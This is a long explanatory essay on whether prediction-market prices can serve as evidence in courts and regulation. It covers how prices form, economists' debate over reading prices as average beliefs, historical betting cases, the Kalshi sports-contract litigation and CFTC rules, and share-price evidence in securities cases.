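# Prediction-market prices as evidence in courts and regulation

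## What a market price says and what courts ask of evidence

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on whether a stated event happens. The usual contract, called an event contract, pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. People commonly read a price of 40 cents as a 40% chance that the event will happen, which is called the contract's implied probability. There are contracts on elections, inflation figures, court rulings, hurricanes and football matches.

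A lawyer will eventually cite a prediction-market price in a hearing to show, for example, that a merger had a 40% chance of closing as of March. The judge will then have to decide whether to consider the price and, if so, what it is evidence of. No published ruling appears to have admitted a prediction-market price as proof of how likely an event was, so guidance has to come from related disputes over share prices, betting odds and trading records, and from the ordinary rules of evidence.

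Prediction markets are now large enough for the use of their prices as evidence to come up. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US federal regulator of futures and event contracts, first approved a prediction market as an exchange in 2004. According to the CFTC's proposed rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), trading on the prediction markets it registers passed $25 billion in 2025, which is still small beside a futures market with a notional value of around $31 trillion. Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, put the number of listed contracts at roughly 220 in all of 2021 and at more than 8,000 in May 2026 alone. The CFTC says that the prices offer "informational value as to the probability" of an event, but stops short of calling a price a probability.

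### How a contract gets its price

A prediction market's price comes from orders that traders place against each other, whereas a bookmaker sets and adjusts the odds. *How are prices determined?*, a help page from Kalshi, one of the largest US exchanges, describes the basic mechanism. If one person will pay 70 cents for "Yes" and another will pay 30 cents for "No", the exchange pairs them because together they have put up the dollar that one of them will collect. At a Yes price of 40 cents, the No buyer puts in 60.

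Unmatched orders wait in a list called the order book. The highest price anyone in the book will pay for Yes is the bid, the lowest price at which anyone will sell is the ask, and the difference between them is the spread. If the bid is 38 cents, the ask is 42, and the last trade was at 45, it is unclear which number to treat as the market price.

Suppose a trader can sell a contract now for 38 cents or buy one for 42, and the last trade was at 45. Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, would display the midpoint of the current quotes, 40%. Kalshi would display the last trade, 45%, according to Maresca (2026), *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* Neither figure is a mistake, and the last trade lies outside the current quotes because the orders have moved since it happened.

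The age of a displayed price can matter a good deal. Angelini (2026), in *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs*, collected Kalshi prices on US inflation releases at fixed times before each announcement. The latest available price was on average about six hours older than the chosen time, and in the worst case more than 23 hours older. If news broke at noon and the last trade was at nine, the displayed price is evidence of the market's estimate at nine, before the news.

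Display rules can also change the displayed probability when nobody has changed their mind about the outcome. Polymarket switches from the midpoint to the last trade whenever the spread exceeds 10 cents. If the trader bidding 38 cents in the same book cancels the order, the next best bid is 30 cents and the spread widens to 12 cents. The displayed probability then rises from 40% to 45%, the last trade price, even though buying interest has fallen.

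Spreads of a few cents are common. In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach found that the median spread on Polymarket, in basis points, was more than three times as wide for contracts priced under 10 cents as for those priced between 40 and 60 cents. The headline figure also doesn't show liquidity, meaning how much can be traded without moving the price. An order book with ten contracts on offer at 42 cents shows the same 40% as one with fifty thousand.

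Quotes on related contracts can contradict each other. Inflation above 0.4% cannot be more likely than inflation above 0.3%, because any rate above 0.4% is also above 0.3%. Stale or lopsided quotes can still imply that it is, and Angelini had to set the resulting negative probabilities to zero and rescale the rest. The adjustment is sensible, but an opposing lawyer would want to know about it.

Anyone who offers "40%" as evidence needs to name the exchange, the contract, the time and the kind of price. Polymarket's *Prices and Order Books*, a guide for programmers, describes separate feeds for the best price on each side, the midpoint and the spread. The order book Polymarket returns also includes the last trade, so a careful witness can at least choose one kind of price and explain the choice.

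### Whether the price is the average belief

Suppose the parties agree that the price was 40 cents. Concluding that traders, on average, thought the event 40% likely requires an argument, and for a long time nobody had supplied one. Polymarket's documentation encourages this conclusion under the heading "Prices Are Probabilities". Kalshi's *Price Graph* is more cautious and says that the graphs "don't offer absolute probabilities", only the consensus beliefs of participants, but even that claim needs an argument.

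In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004), a working paper that *Economics Letters* published in 2006, the economist Charles Manski worked out what a price reveals in a simple case. Traders hold different beliefs, and each has a limited budget unrelated to those beliefs. They are risk-neutral, so they care only about expected profit, and each is too small to move the price. Each trader therefore stakes the whole budget on Yes if their own probability is above the price, and on No if it is below.

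Suppose 100 traders each spend a dollar, and a Yes contract costs 40 cents and a No contract 60 cents. The market balances when traders buy the same number of each. This happens when 40 traders buy Yes and 60 buy No, since each group then buys 100 contracts. Traders buy Yes if they think the event is more than 40% likely, so the price is 40 cents when 40% of them think so. In general, the price p equals the share of traders who think the event's probability is greater than p.

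The price reflects how many people's beliefs are above or below it, but not how far those beliefs are from it. At one extreme, the sixty No buyers are certain the event won't happen and the forty Yes buyers think it barely more than 40% likely, so the average belief is about 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. At the other, the sixty No buyers think it just under 40% likely and the forty Yes buyers are certain it will happen, so the average is about 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4, or 0.64. In general, the average belief at a price p can lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p². The range is widest for a 50-cent contract (0.25 to 0.75) and narrows toward either end, running from about 0.90 to just under 1 at 95 cents.

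The simple reading still fails when traders learn from the price, provided that learning never moves anyone's belief from one side of the price to the other. If richer traders hold different beliefs from poorer ones, the bound applies to the average belief weighted by money. If traders dislike risk, the price also reflects how strongly they dislike it. Manski suggested that asking informed people directly might be a better way to learn what they expect.

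Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz, two economists who had themselves used such prices as forecasts, replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006) by changing the assumption about how people bet. Very few people put everything they have on a small disagreement. The paper instead assumes that traders have logarithmic utility, a standard way to model the idea that each further dollar matters less the more you have. A trader with wealth y who believes the probability is q when the price is p then buys y(q − p)/(p(1 − p)) contracts, or sells if the figure is negative. Someone with $1,000 who believes 50% when the price is 40 cents buys about 417 contracts for roughly $167. In Manski's model, the same person spends the full $1,000 on 2,500 contracts.

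Because each trader's bet now grows in proportion to the difference between their belief and the price, purchases and sales balance when the price equals the average belief (weighted by wealth, if wealth and belief are correlated). With other attitudes to risk, the price no longer matches the average belief exactly, but the gap is usually small. When beliefs were spread evenly over a 10-point range, it was typically within one percentage point. Wolfers and Zitzewitz called Manski's case a worst case.

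On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, the contract on George W. Bush's re-election stood at 55 cents, while in polls about 62% of the public thought Bush was more likely to win. When they fitted a range of betting models and belief distributions to these two figures, their estimates of the average belief that Bush would win ranged from 54% to 59%. They also compared market prices on American football games with the probabilities stated by entrants in a forecasting contest, about 1,320 per game, and found that prices were close to the average or median. This comparison is indirect because the contest entrants were not the people trading.

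The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they asked different questions. Manski asked which average beliefs a price rules out, and found that it rules out few. Wolfers and Zitzewitz asked where the average probably lies if people bet in ordinary ways, and found that it is near the price, with more doubt when the price is close to $0 or $1 or when opinions are very spread out. The second question is usually the more useful one for a court. But answering it requires assumptions about how traders behave, and a witness who goes from "the price was 40 cents" to "traders thought it about 40% likely" has to be able to defend them.

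Prices can also differ from traders' beliefs when an event is far off. In Maresca's example, a trader thinks a 50-cent contract is worth 60 cents. She expects to gain ten cents whether the event is tomorrow or five years away, but over five years she could earn more elsewhere, so she doesn't buy. As a result, prices on distant events drift towards 50%. Estimates of this bias vary widely. Maresca cites an earlier study of real trades that found a bias of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points, but in Maresca's own simulations, which used language models as traders, the bias was 0.72 points for a two-year wait. Kalshi and Polymarket now pay interest on open positions, which should reduce it. The bias is relevant to courts because lawsuits often concern events years away.

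Traders can agree on a price that does not reflect their combined knowledge. *A Note on Prediction Markets* (Dawid and Mortera, 2018) gives an example in which two experts each see a different toss of a fair coin and forecast whether the two tosses match. Each expert puts the probability at 50%, and neither learns anything from hearing the other's forecast. The forecast therefore stays at 50%, even though their two observations together determine the answer.

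A different response to Manski is to ask why the average belief should matter. *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called his paper "something of a red herring", since the case for these markets was always that the price forecasts well. A price can be a good forecast without being anyone's belief, and only checking prices against outcomes can settle whether it is a good forecast. Prices broadly do well on this test, though Burgi, Deng and Whelan found the familiar overpricing of longshots on Kalshi. But forecasting accuracy does not help someone who offers the price to show what people thought.

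### What courts ask

This section uses the US federal courts' terms for deciding how a number can serve as evidence, and many other legal systems have similar ones. Arbitrators and regulators usually work under looser rules, so arguments before them are mostly about how much weight the evidence deserves.

Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable than it would be without the evidence. This is a low standard, and a lot of weak evidence meets it.

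Hearsay is a statement made outside the hearing and offered to prove that it is true. Courts generally exclude it, with many exceptions, because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it.

Expert evidence is opinion from a witness with special knowledge. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side calling the expert must show that the opinion rests on sufficient facts and on a reliable method that was reliably applied.

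Judicial notice lets a court accept without proof a fact that nobody could reasonably dispute, such as the day of the week on which a date fell.

The standard of proof is how convinced the decision-maker must be. In most civil cases that means more likely than not, and in criminal cases beyond reasonable doubt.

The standard of proof is separate from the price, though both look like probabilities. The lawyer with the merger does not automatically lose because 40% is less than half. If she has to prove that, as of March, the merger had a 40% chance of closing, she must persuade the judge that this figure is more likely than not to be right. If she has to prove that the merger would have closed, a 40-cent price is evidence against her.

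### Four things a price can be offered to prove

So the first thing to settle is which fact the price is meant to establish. There are four candidates.

1. How likely an event is. A company asks a court to value a licence that becomes worthless if a bill passes, and offers the 40-cent contract on the bill.
2. What something is worth. An estate holds 10,000 of those contracts, and the tax authority wants a figure.
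3. What a trader knew or did. In May 2026, as Macey and Enriques recount, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer who had allegedly made about $1.2 million trading on the company's unreleased search rankings.
4. What informed people expected at a past date. A supplier claims that in the autumn of 2002 nobody could have expected Saddam Hussein to fall, and the other side produces the price of a contract on exactly that.

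The objections above affect these cases differently. Valuing the estate's contracts requires no theory of belief, because the price itself is in dispute. The value does depend on the order book. At the bid of 38 cents the holding is worth $3,800, if there are enough buyers, and nobody is currently offering the $4,500 implied by the last trade. In the engineer's case the accuracy of the market hardly matters, because the evidence is the record of who bought what and when. The licence case depends on the track record of similar contracts. A long list of contracts priced around 40 cents, of which about 40% paid out, would help the company more than any model of how traders bet.

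Manski's bound applies to the supplier's case, and his paper contains the relevant example. At the start of October 2002, a contract paying $1 if Saddam Hussein was out of power by June 2003 traded at 75 cents. On Manski's assumptions, the traders' average belief lay somewhere between about 56% and 94%. All of that range is above one half, so the price would hurt the supplier even at the bottom of it. But the price could not show that the people trading on a betting site were the informed people the contract dispute is about.

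## Whether bets on events are lawful: from Lord Mansfield to Kalshi

The contract on Saddam Hussein's fall was a bet, and courts and legislatures have changed their minds about bets several times. Their current view matters to anyone citing a price, because when a state bans a contract, its residents drop out of the market, and an exchange that loses enough states may stop listing the contract.

### Bets in the English courts

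In eighteenth-century England, a bet was generally an ordinary contract. The winner could sue for the stake, and a jury would decide who had won.

Judges also used fictional bets to settle questions of fact. The Court of Chancery, which handled matters such as trusts and estates, had no jury, but it could send a disputed fact to a common-law court through a feigned issue. William Blackstone described the procedure in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* in the 1760s. In his example, a pretended plaintiff claims to have bet the defendant £5 that A is the heir of B, and sues for the money. The defendant admits the bet, which never took place, but denies that A is the heir, so the jury has only that question to decide. Its verdict then goes back to Chancery. Because the fictional bet had no odds, it gave the jury no evidence about the answer.

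*Jones v Randall* (1774) concerned a real bet on whether the House of Lords would reverse a Chancery decree. Lord Mansfield, the Chief Justice of the King's Bench, found no statute or precedent against the bet, so he asked whether it offended morality or public policy. He held that it did not, since nothing suggested fraud or an attempt to sway the Lords. A bet with a judge or peer hearing the appeal would have been different, because it could disguise a bribe.

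*Da Costa v Jones* (1778) concerned a bet on whether the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat and former soldier living in London, was a woman. Brokers had been selling policies on the question for years, and in 1777 a jury hearing a dispute over another policy had found that d'Eon was a woman. Da Costa also won a jury verdict, but the court refused to give judgment on it. Mansfield accepted that bets on indifferent matters were generally valid, but he objected that this one invited indecent evidence and injured a third person who had no part in it. A court would hear such evidence if somebody's rights depended on it, but two strangers could not create the need for it by betting. When d'Eon died in 1810, a surgeon examined the body and reported male anatomy, so the 1777 jury had probably decided the question wrongly on the terms the bettors had in mind.

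Other judgments added to the list of bets that courts would not enforce:

- *Allen v Hearn* (1785) ruled out a bet between two voters on the result of their own election, because it gave them a reason to vote for something other than the better candidate.
- *Atherfold v Beard* (1788) ruled out a bet on the yield of the hop tax, since a trial would have meant an inquiry into the public revenue.
- *Gilbert v Sykes* (1812) involved a baronet who took a hundred guineas from a clergyman and promised him a guinea a day for as long as Napoleon lived. The court would not enforce a contract that gave one Englishman a stake in an enemy's survival and another a stake in his assassination.

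The Gaming Act 1845 replaced this case-by-case approach with a flat rule that every contract "by way of gaming or wagering" was void. The Act did not make betting a crime, but a winner had no remedy against a loser who refused to pay. It also let courts put a question of fact to a jury directly, so they no longer needed the feigned issue.

The Gambling Act 2005 ended the rule against enforcing bets. Under section 335, in force since September 2007, a contract is not unenforceable merely because it relates to gambling. Winning bettors in Great Britain can therefore sue again, much as they could in Mansfield's day. Operators need a licence, and the general rules against illegal contracts still apply. The old objections to particular bets now have to fit within those general rules.

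### Speculation, gambling and the US regulator

American courts also had to distinguish bets from trades. In *Board of Trade v Christie Grain* (1905), the Chicago Board of Trade, a grain exchange, sued to stop bucket shops from taking its price quotations without permission. Bucket shops let customers bet on grain prices without buying any grain. The defendants argued that the Board's own members were gambling, because most of their contracts ended without delivery of any grain, and that a court should not protect quotations produced by gambling.

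Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the Supreme Court majority, disagreed. If a trader buys 5,000 bushels for May delivery from one member and later sells 5,000 for May to another, her obligations cancel, and she pays or collects the difference in price. Holmes held that this kind of set-off had the same legal effect as delivery. The bucket shop's customers had no grain contract to set off. Many of the traders were merchants protecting themselves against price changes, and Holmes thought speculation by competent people was also useful, calling it "the self-adjustment of society to the probable".

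Holmes added that the Board would own its quotations even if the trading behind them were illegal. "The statistics of crime are property to the same extent as any other statistics", he wrote. He was discussing ownership of the figures, which is a separate question from whether a court would admit them as proof.

His distinction works less well for contracts on events. A wheat contract usually involves a farmer or miller with a risk to pass on, but a contract on an election or a football match may involve nobody like that. Congress has dealt with this only in stages, through amendments to the Commodity Exchange Act, the federal statute on futures trading. In 1974 Congress created the CFTC and gave it exclusive jurisdiction over futures exchanges. In 2000 it extended the Act to certain events that have economic consequences and are beyond the parties' control.

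Meanwhile, the first modern prediction market operated with informal permission. The University of Iowa opened the Iowa Electronic Markets in 1988 as a teaching and research project on elections. In 1992 and 1993 CFTC staff sent the university no-action letters, in which they promised only not to recommend enforcement if it kept to certain conditions. The markets could not charge commissions, and no trader could put in more than $500. Staff did not decide in the letters that election contracts were lawful. Because of the $500 limit, some of the longest price records that researchers use come from a market with very small stakes.

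The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, brought "swaps" under the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction. The present litigation centres on the Act's definition of a swap. The Act also lets the CFTC prohibit an event contract as contrary to the public interest if it involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, activity that is illegal under federal or state law, or something similar that the CFTC specifies.

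CFTC Rule 40.11 went further than the statute by providing that an exchange "shall not list" contracts involving the named activities. But exchanges can list a contract without prior approval by certifying to the CFTC that it complies with the law, and they can open trading on the next business day. The CFTC can then start a 90-day review. It used this power in 2012 to stop Nadex, a derivatives exchange, from listing political contracts, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don't Predict (and Those Who Do)* describes.

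In January 2022 the CFTC found that Polymarket had offered event contracts since 2020 without registering as an exchange. The company paid a $1.4 million penalty and agreed to wind down the markets that broke the rules. It continued to serve customers outside the United States, and has since returned to the country through a separate, federally licensed exchange, Polymarket US. Anyone citing a "Polymarket price" therefore has to specify which exchange it came from, because the two have different traders and legal positions.

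Kalshi took the other route and obtained a federal licence in 2020. When it tried to list contracts on which party would control Congress, the CFTC voted 3–2 in September 2023 to prohibit them. The agency argued that buying such a contract was gaming and was illegal under state laws against betting on elections. Kalshi sued. In *KalshiEX v CFTC* (2024), the federal district court in Washington held that the special rule concerns the event a contract refers to, not the act of buying the contract. According to National Law Review, the court read "gaming" to mean playing games or playing them for stakes. An election is not a game, and holding one is not illegal, so the special rule did not apply. The court's reading is attractive because buying any event contract resembles placing a bet, so the CFTC's approach could have brought nearly all of them under the rule.

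The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the ruling, so Americans could trade on the 2024 election on a licensed exchange. The CFTC dropped its appeal after the change of administration. In January 2025 Kalshi began listing sports contracts.

### Are sports contracts swaps?

Those contracts started the current dispute. States license, tax and in some cases ban sports betting. Several of them ordered Kalshi to stop, and Kalshi asked federal courts to block the orders, citing preemption, the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. Kalshi argues that sports contracts are swaps and that states may not regulate swaps traded on a federally licensed exchange.

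Under the Commodity Exchange Act, a swap includes a contract whose payment depends on "the occurrence, nonoccurrence, or the extent of the occurrence" of an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence".

The Third Circuit's *KalshiEX, LLC v. Flaherty* (2026), the first decision by a federal appeals court, read these words literally. Judge Porter, writing for the majority, pointed out that the result of a match can affect sponsors, advertisers, television networks, teams and the towns they play in. The majority thought that was enough, because the statute requires only an association with a potential consequence. New Jersey had objected that bingo and table tennis would become swaps too. The majority answered that Kalshi had not claimed this, and that Congress had authorised the CFTC and the securities regulator to refine the definition if strange cases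 arose.

The Ninth Circuit's *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026), on Nevada's gambling laws, reached the opposite result. The court reasoned that people call the World Series an event but do not usually call the Dodgers winning it one. It also reasoned that the word "associated" would exclude almost nothing if any downstream effect on anybody's income were enough, so it required an inherent connection between the event and an economic consequence. Finally, it distinguished ordinary swaps, which help businesses hedge, from sports contracts, which "create risk" for consumers "where none previously existed". Holmes had relied on a similar distinction in 1905.

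The court's most damaging point is that, on Kalshi's argument, people who bet on sports at casinos would seem to be breaking federal law. The same Act bars ordinary people from entering into a swap anywhere except on a licensed exchange. If a contract on the Raiders winning by more than 7.5 points is a swap on Kalshi, the identical bet at Caesars Sportsbook would seem to be a swap too. Kalshi replied that it does not set the odds or profit when customers lose. The judges found that the definition of a swap does not depend on who takes the other side of a bet.

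They also doubted that Congress would give a futures regulator authority over a national gambling industry through a few general words in a Wall Street reform law. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear language before they conclude that Congress gave an agency power of that size. Americans bet almost $150 billion on sport in 2024, and states and tribes have long regulated gambling.

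The Ninth Circuit also used Kalshi's earlier litigation against it, quoting and agreeing with an argument the company had made in 2024. While defending its election contracts, Kalshi had told the appeals court in Washington that a contract involves gaming if it depends on a game, such as the Super Bowl, and that Congress did not want sports betting on derivatives markets.

The linguistic argument seems to me the weakest of these.

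If "who won" is an outcome and not an event, then the winner of an election is also an outcome, even though elections plainly have economic consequences. Requiring an inherent economic connection draws a more sensible line. It would include an interest-rate decision, an inflation figure or a merger, but exclude the margin of victory in a Raiders game. The court left election contracts for the district judge to consider first, and it accepted that states cannot regulate weather or interest-rate swaps on a licensed exchange.

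### Does federal law displace state gambling law?

Federal law can preempt state law in three ways. A federal statute can explicitly displace state law (express preemption), regulate a subject so thoroughly that it leaves states no room to regulate (field preemption), or conflict with a state law, either because nobody can obey both or because the state law frustrates the federal law's purpose (conflict preemption).

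The Third Circuit relied on field and conflict preemption. Field preemption depends largely on how a court defines the field. New Jersey described it as gambling, which states have always regulated, but the majority described it as trading on federally licensed exchanges, which Congress placed under the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction. The majority also found a conflict, because Congress had created the CFTC to replace a patchwork of state rules, which New Jersey's ban would bring back.

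Judge Roth dissented. She conceded that sports contracts "fit comfortably" within a plain reading of the definition of a swap, but she thought the question was hard and that she did not need to decide it. She started from the presumption against preemption, under which federal law displaces a traditional state power only if Congress clearly meant it to. She reasoned that trading on licensed exchanges is only part of futures trading, so control of that part does not show a clear intention to override gambling law. The Act also preserves some state authority, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that federal law leaves states no room in the field.

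Roth saw no real conflict either. Kalshi had argued that federal rules require it to give everyone impartial access, and that it therefore could not exclude New Jersey. She read those rules as a ban on discriminating among the traders in a market, with no duty to offer every market in every state. And Rule 40.11 already prohibited gaming contracts. A state that bans what a federal regulation also bans hardly obstructs federal policy, even if the agency has chosen not to enforce its regulation.

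The Ninth Circuit adopted that last point, but its view of preemption was closer to the Third Circuit's than the opposite results suggest. It held that the Act expressly preempts state regulation of swaps on licensed exchanges, and Nevada won only because the judges thought sports contracts were not swaps. If the Supreme Court decided that they are, most of the Ninth Circuit's reasoning on preemption would favour Kalshi, and Nevada would have to rely on Rule 40.11 and the argument that its laws are aimed at gambling.

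Ohio and Tennessee won on broader grounds in *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026), where a three-judge panel of the Sixth Circuit decided their cases together. According to Tupikova's *Sixth Circuit Rules 3-0 That Ohio and Tennessee Can Enforce Gambling Law* (2026), the panel held that sports contracts are not swaps, and that federal law would not shield them from state gambling law even if they were. To win, Kalshi would have to overturn both holdings.

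The Fourth Circuit sided with Maryland in November, but its ruling gives other courts less guidance because there is no single opinion of the court. InGame's *Kalshi Traders Doubting LSU Gets Banished From The SEC This Year* (2026), a live blog on the industry, reports that the two judges in the majority wrote separate opinions and that the third dissented.

All four rulings concern preliminary injunctions, temporary orders made while a case continues. The judges estimated Kalshi's chances of winning and used different thresholds. In the Third Circuit a company needs only a "reasonable" chance, which can be below 50 percent.

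### The position in early December 2026

| Appeals court | States | Result | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | New Jersey | 2–1 for Kalshi, 6 April | New Jersey has petitioned the Supreme Court |
| Ninth | Nevada | 3–0 against Kalshi, 28 August | The court refused a rehearing on 4 November |
| Sixth | Ohio, Tennessee | 3–0 against Kalshi, 25 September | Kalshi has asked the full court to rehear the case |
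| Fourth | Maryland | 2–1 against Kalshi, mid-November | Kalshi has until 16 December to seek a rehearing |
| Second | New York, Connecticut | No ruling on the merits | On 3 November the court refused to block enforcement during the appeals |

The cases above are only the appeals. DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Litigation Tracker*, the source of most of the dates above, counted 146 lawsuits in 31 states and the District of Columbia in late November. Utah charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies in October. Kalshi paused its business there on 23 November, and the state then asked the court to drop the charges while keeping the right to refile them. The same day, a federal judge in New Mexico barred Kalshi from offering sports contracts to people on the lands of four tribes. According to InGame, she reasoned that a trade takes place where the bettor is. If other courts agree, a single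 Kalshi price on a football match could reflect both lawful and unlawful trades.

The federal regulator, the CFTC, firmly supports Kalshi. In January its new chairman, Michael Selig, told staff to withdraw a 2024 proposal to restrict political and sports contracts, according to K&L Gates' *2026 Mid Year Prediction Market Report* (2026). The CFTC has since sued several states, and from October it issued a series of rules that bear on the court cases.

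The October measures address the casino problem. The CFTC adopted an interim rule, which applies before public comment, and proposed a second rule. According to InGame, the two rules together class event contracts, including those on sport, as swaps, but not sportsbook bets or casino games. A customer's bet at Caesars would therefore not be a swap. It is doubtful whether courts will accept this distinction. Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* (2024), judges interpret statutes for themselves and do not defer to an agency's reading merely because the text is unclear. Kalshi's supporters can answer that Congress expressly gave the agencies power to define swaps further, and under *Loper Bright* courts must respect such grants within their limits.

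In November Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, refused to protect Novig, a sports-focused prediction market, from the state's gambling laws. She gave the CFTC's measures little weight because the only meaningful difference she could see between sports contracts and ordinary sports bets was who regulated them. Novig had also offered only hypothetical examples of businesses hedging with sports contracts.

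The CFTC then finished two rules within two weeks. The first, announced on 23 November, changes how exchanges report data on event contracts. From 29 January 2027 exchanges must also collect data on traders' identities, according to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026). This should make their records more useful in insider-trading cases. The second, approved on 4 December, rewrites Rule 40.11. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) describes the change as replacing blanket bans with a two-step public-interest test. On 3 December the CFTC also proposed strict rules on advertising to retail customers, which have no force until it adopts them.

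The rewritten Rule 40.11 removes an argument that the states have relied on heavily. The Ninth Circuit stressed that the ban on gaming contracts applied until the CFTC amended it. Judge Lee, who agreed with the result, wrote that the special rule gave him pause, since Congress seemed to have left the CFTC a choice about whether to ban gaming contracts. He thought he could leave the problem alone because Rule 40.11 had settled the matter, which the new version will no longer do. But the new version takes effect 60 days after publication, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026), so not before February 2027. It also cannot change the definition of a swap, on which Nevada, Ohio and Tennessee won.

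Exchanges meanwhile face contradictory instructions. In August the Ninth Circuit suggested that Kalshi could obey Nevada law by using geographic restrictions, as other gambling companies do. On 5 November the CFTC issued an advisory ordering prediction markets to drop such restrictions within 30 days. Nine Democratic senators asked the agency to reverse the advisory. A former CFTC lawyer told InGame that the advisory could help exchanges argue that nobody can comply with both state and federal law, the classic case for conflict preemption.

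For someone citing a price, the legal risk varies greatly with the contract's subject. Contracts on inflation, interest rates or mergers have an obvious economic connection and look fairly safe under any of the appeals courts' definitions of a swap, though the Sixth Circuit's second holding could expose even these if a state's gambling law covered them. Election contracts are less certain. Sports contracts are in real danger, and they made up more than 90% of Kalshi's trades in 2025 and brought in 95% of its revenue. An exchange that lost them might keep its inflation contracts, but with fewer traders and thinner order books.

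The Supreme Court has not yet agreed to settle the dispute. New Jersey petitioned on 2 September, and Robinhood and Crypto.com's exchange, which lost in the Ninth Circuit, followed within days. The petitions include Nos. 26-299 and 26-344. Ohio and 38 other states or jurisdictions

 have backed New Jersey's request, together with the District of Columbia, the National Football League and the Cabazon Band, as Tupikova (2026), in *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*, reports. Four of the nine justices must vote to hear a case. The Court has twice given Kalshi more time to respond to New Jersey, and no petition had succeeded by late November.

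The Court's choice of case could affect how much it resolves. Garman, in *The Preemption Gap In Prediction Market High Court Petitions*, warns that one of the three petitions would not let the justices reach express preemption, which would leave part of the dispute unsettled. Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, written before the Fourth Circuit ruled, treated the Court's involvement as inevitable and thought it could come this term.

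## Stock prices as proof in securities and valuation cases

American courts have used share prices as evidence for decades. In fraud cases, a share price helps show that a lie reached investors, which requires only that the price respond to news. In appraisal cases, it helps show what a company was worth, so the price must be close to the company's actual value. Someone who cites a 40-cent prediction-market contract as proof that an event had a 40% chance also needs the price to be close to right, so the appraisal cases help them more than the better-known fraud cases do.

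### Relying on an honest price

In 1976 Combustion Engineering began talks about buying Basic Incorporated, which made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry. Over the next two years Basic issued three statements denying that it was in merger talks or knew of any reason for the heavy trading in its shares. In December 1978 its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud.

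Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 must show that they relied on a false statement. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), many of the shareholders had probably never read the company's denials of merger talks, and no court could hold a separate inquiry for each of them. The U.S. Supreme Court let them point to the market price instead. It reasoned that the price of a share in a well-developed market reflects most public information, including false statements, and that people who trade at that price rely on it being undistorted by fraud. Quoting an earlier judgment, it compared the market to an "unpaid agent" who tells the investor what the share is worth. Four justices supported this part of the ruling, two disagreed, and three took no part.

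Basic could rebut the presumption by showing that the professional dealers in its shares already knew about the talks, so its denials had not affected the price. It could also defeat the claim of a shareholder who had disbelieved the denials and sold anyway, perhaps because of political pressure.

The Court also had to decide when merger talks are material, meaning important enough to a reasonable investor that a company may not lie about them. Some lower courts had held that talks were immaterial until the companies agreed on price and structure. The Court rejected that rule and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on a "balancing" of how likely the event is against how much it would matter to the company. Lawyers often shorten this to probability times magnitude. By that formula, a 10% chance of a takeover at a 50% premium adds about 5% to the value of a share, far more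 than a guaranteed new contract worth 1%. The Court did not multiply the two factors, and it quoted an official committee's warning against turning materiality into a numerical formula.

A prediction-market price would often measure the wrong probability. The Court told judges to assess how likely a merger was from evidence inside the company, such as board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations. Traders in a 1978 contract on the Basic merger would have read the same denials as everyone else, so a price of 10 cents would have shown what the public believed after the lie rather than how likely the merger looked to someone who knew the truth. The contract would have been more useful for showing the effect of the lie, since a fall from 30 cents to 10 within an hour of a denial would be good evidence that people believed it.

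### Which markets are efficient enough

The presumption applies only to shares that trade in an efficient market, one whose prices quickly reflect the available information. *Cammer v. Bloom* (1989), a decision of the federal district court in New Jersey, supplied the list of factors that most courts now use to identify one:

1. Trading volume. Experts commonly look for weekly trading of at least 2% of the company's shares.
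2. Analysts. Five professional analysts following the company is a common benchmark, though one court accepted a single analyst.
3. Market makers and arbitrageurs. Market makers stand ready to buy and sell, and arbitrageurs trade against prices that look wrong.
4. Eligibility for Form S-3, a short registration form for established companies. The main hurdle is a market value above $75 million.
5. Cause and effect. The share price should respond promptly to unexpected news about the company.

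Only the last factor tests efficiency directly. The others are indirect signs of efficiency, and some are weak. Bishop, Levy and colleagues point out in *Crypto Litigation and Market Efficiency* (2026) that typical trading volume has tripled since 1989, so the 2% benchmark screens out fewer companies than it did then. They also cite a 1994 study in which volume and analyst coverage predicted efficiency but the number of market makers did not.

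High trading volume can even be evidence that a market is inefficient. In a 2024 case about Bed Bath & Beyond, a struggling American retailer, weekly trading had averaged about thirteen times the total number of shares. Much of it came from a short squeeze that Reddit users had encouraged, in which a rising price forces people who bet against a share to buy it back. The judge treated the trading as a sign that the market had stopped working properly. Another judge could reach the same conclusion about a viral prediction-market contract when a lawyer cites its heavy trading as evidence of efficiency.

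In *Halliburton Co. v. Erica P. John Fund, Inc.* (2014), usually called *Halliburton II*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Halliburton's request to abandon the presumption. Investors had accused the oil-services company of misleading them about its asbestos liabilities, among other things. Halliburton argued that economists no longer believed markets were as efficient as the Court had assumed in *Basic* in 1988. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that efficiency is a matter of degree, and that *Basic* needed only the modest premise that professionals consider most public statements about a company and so affect its price. False statements can therefore affect a stock's price even if that price is inaccurate.

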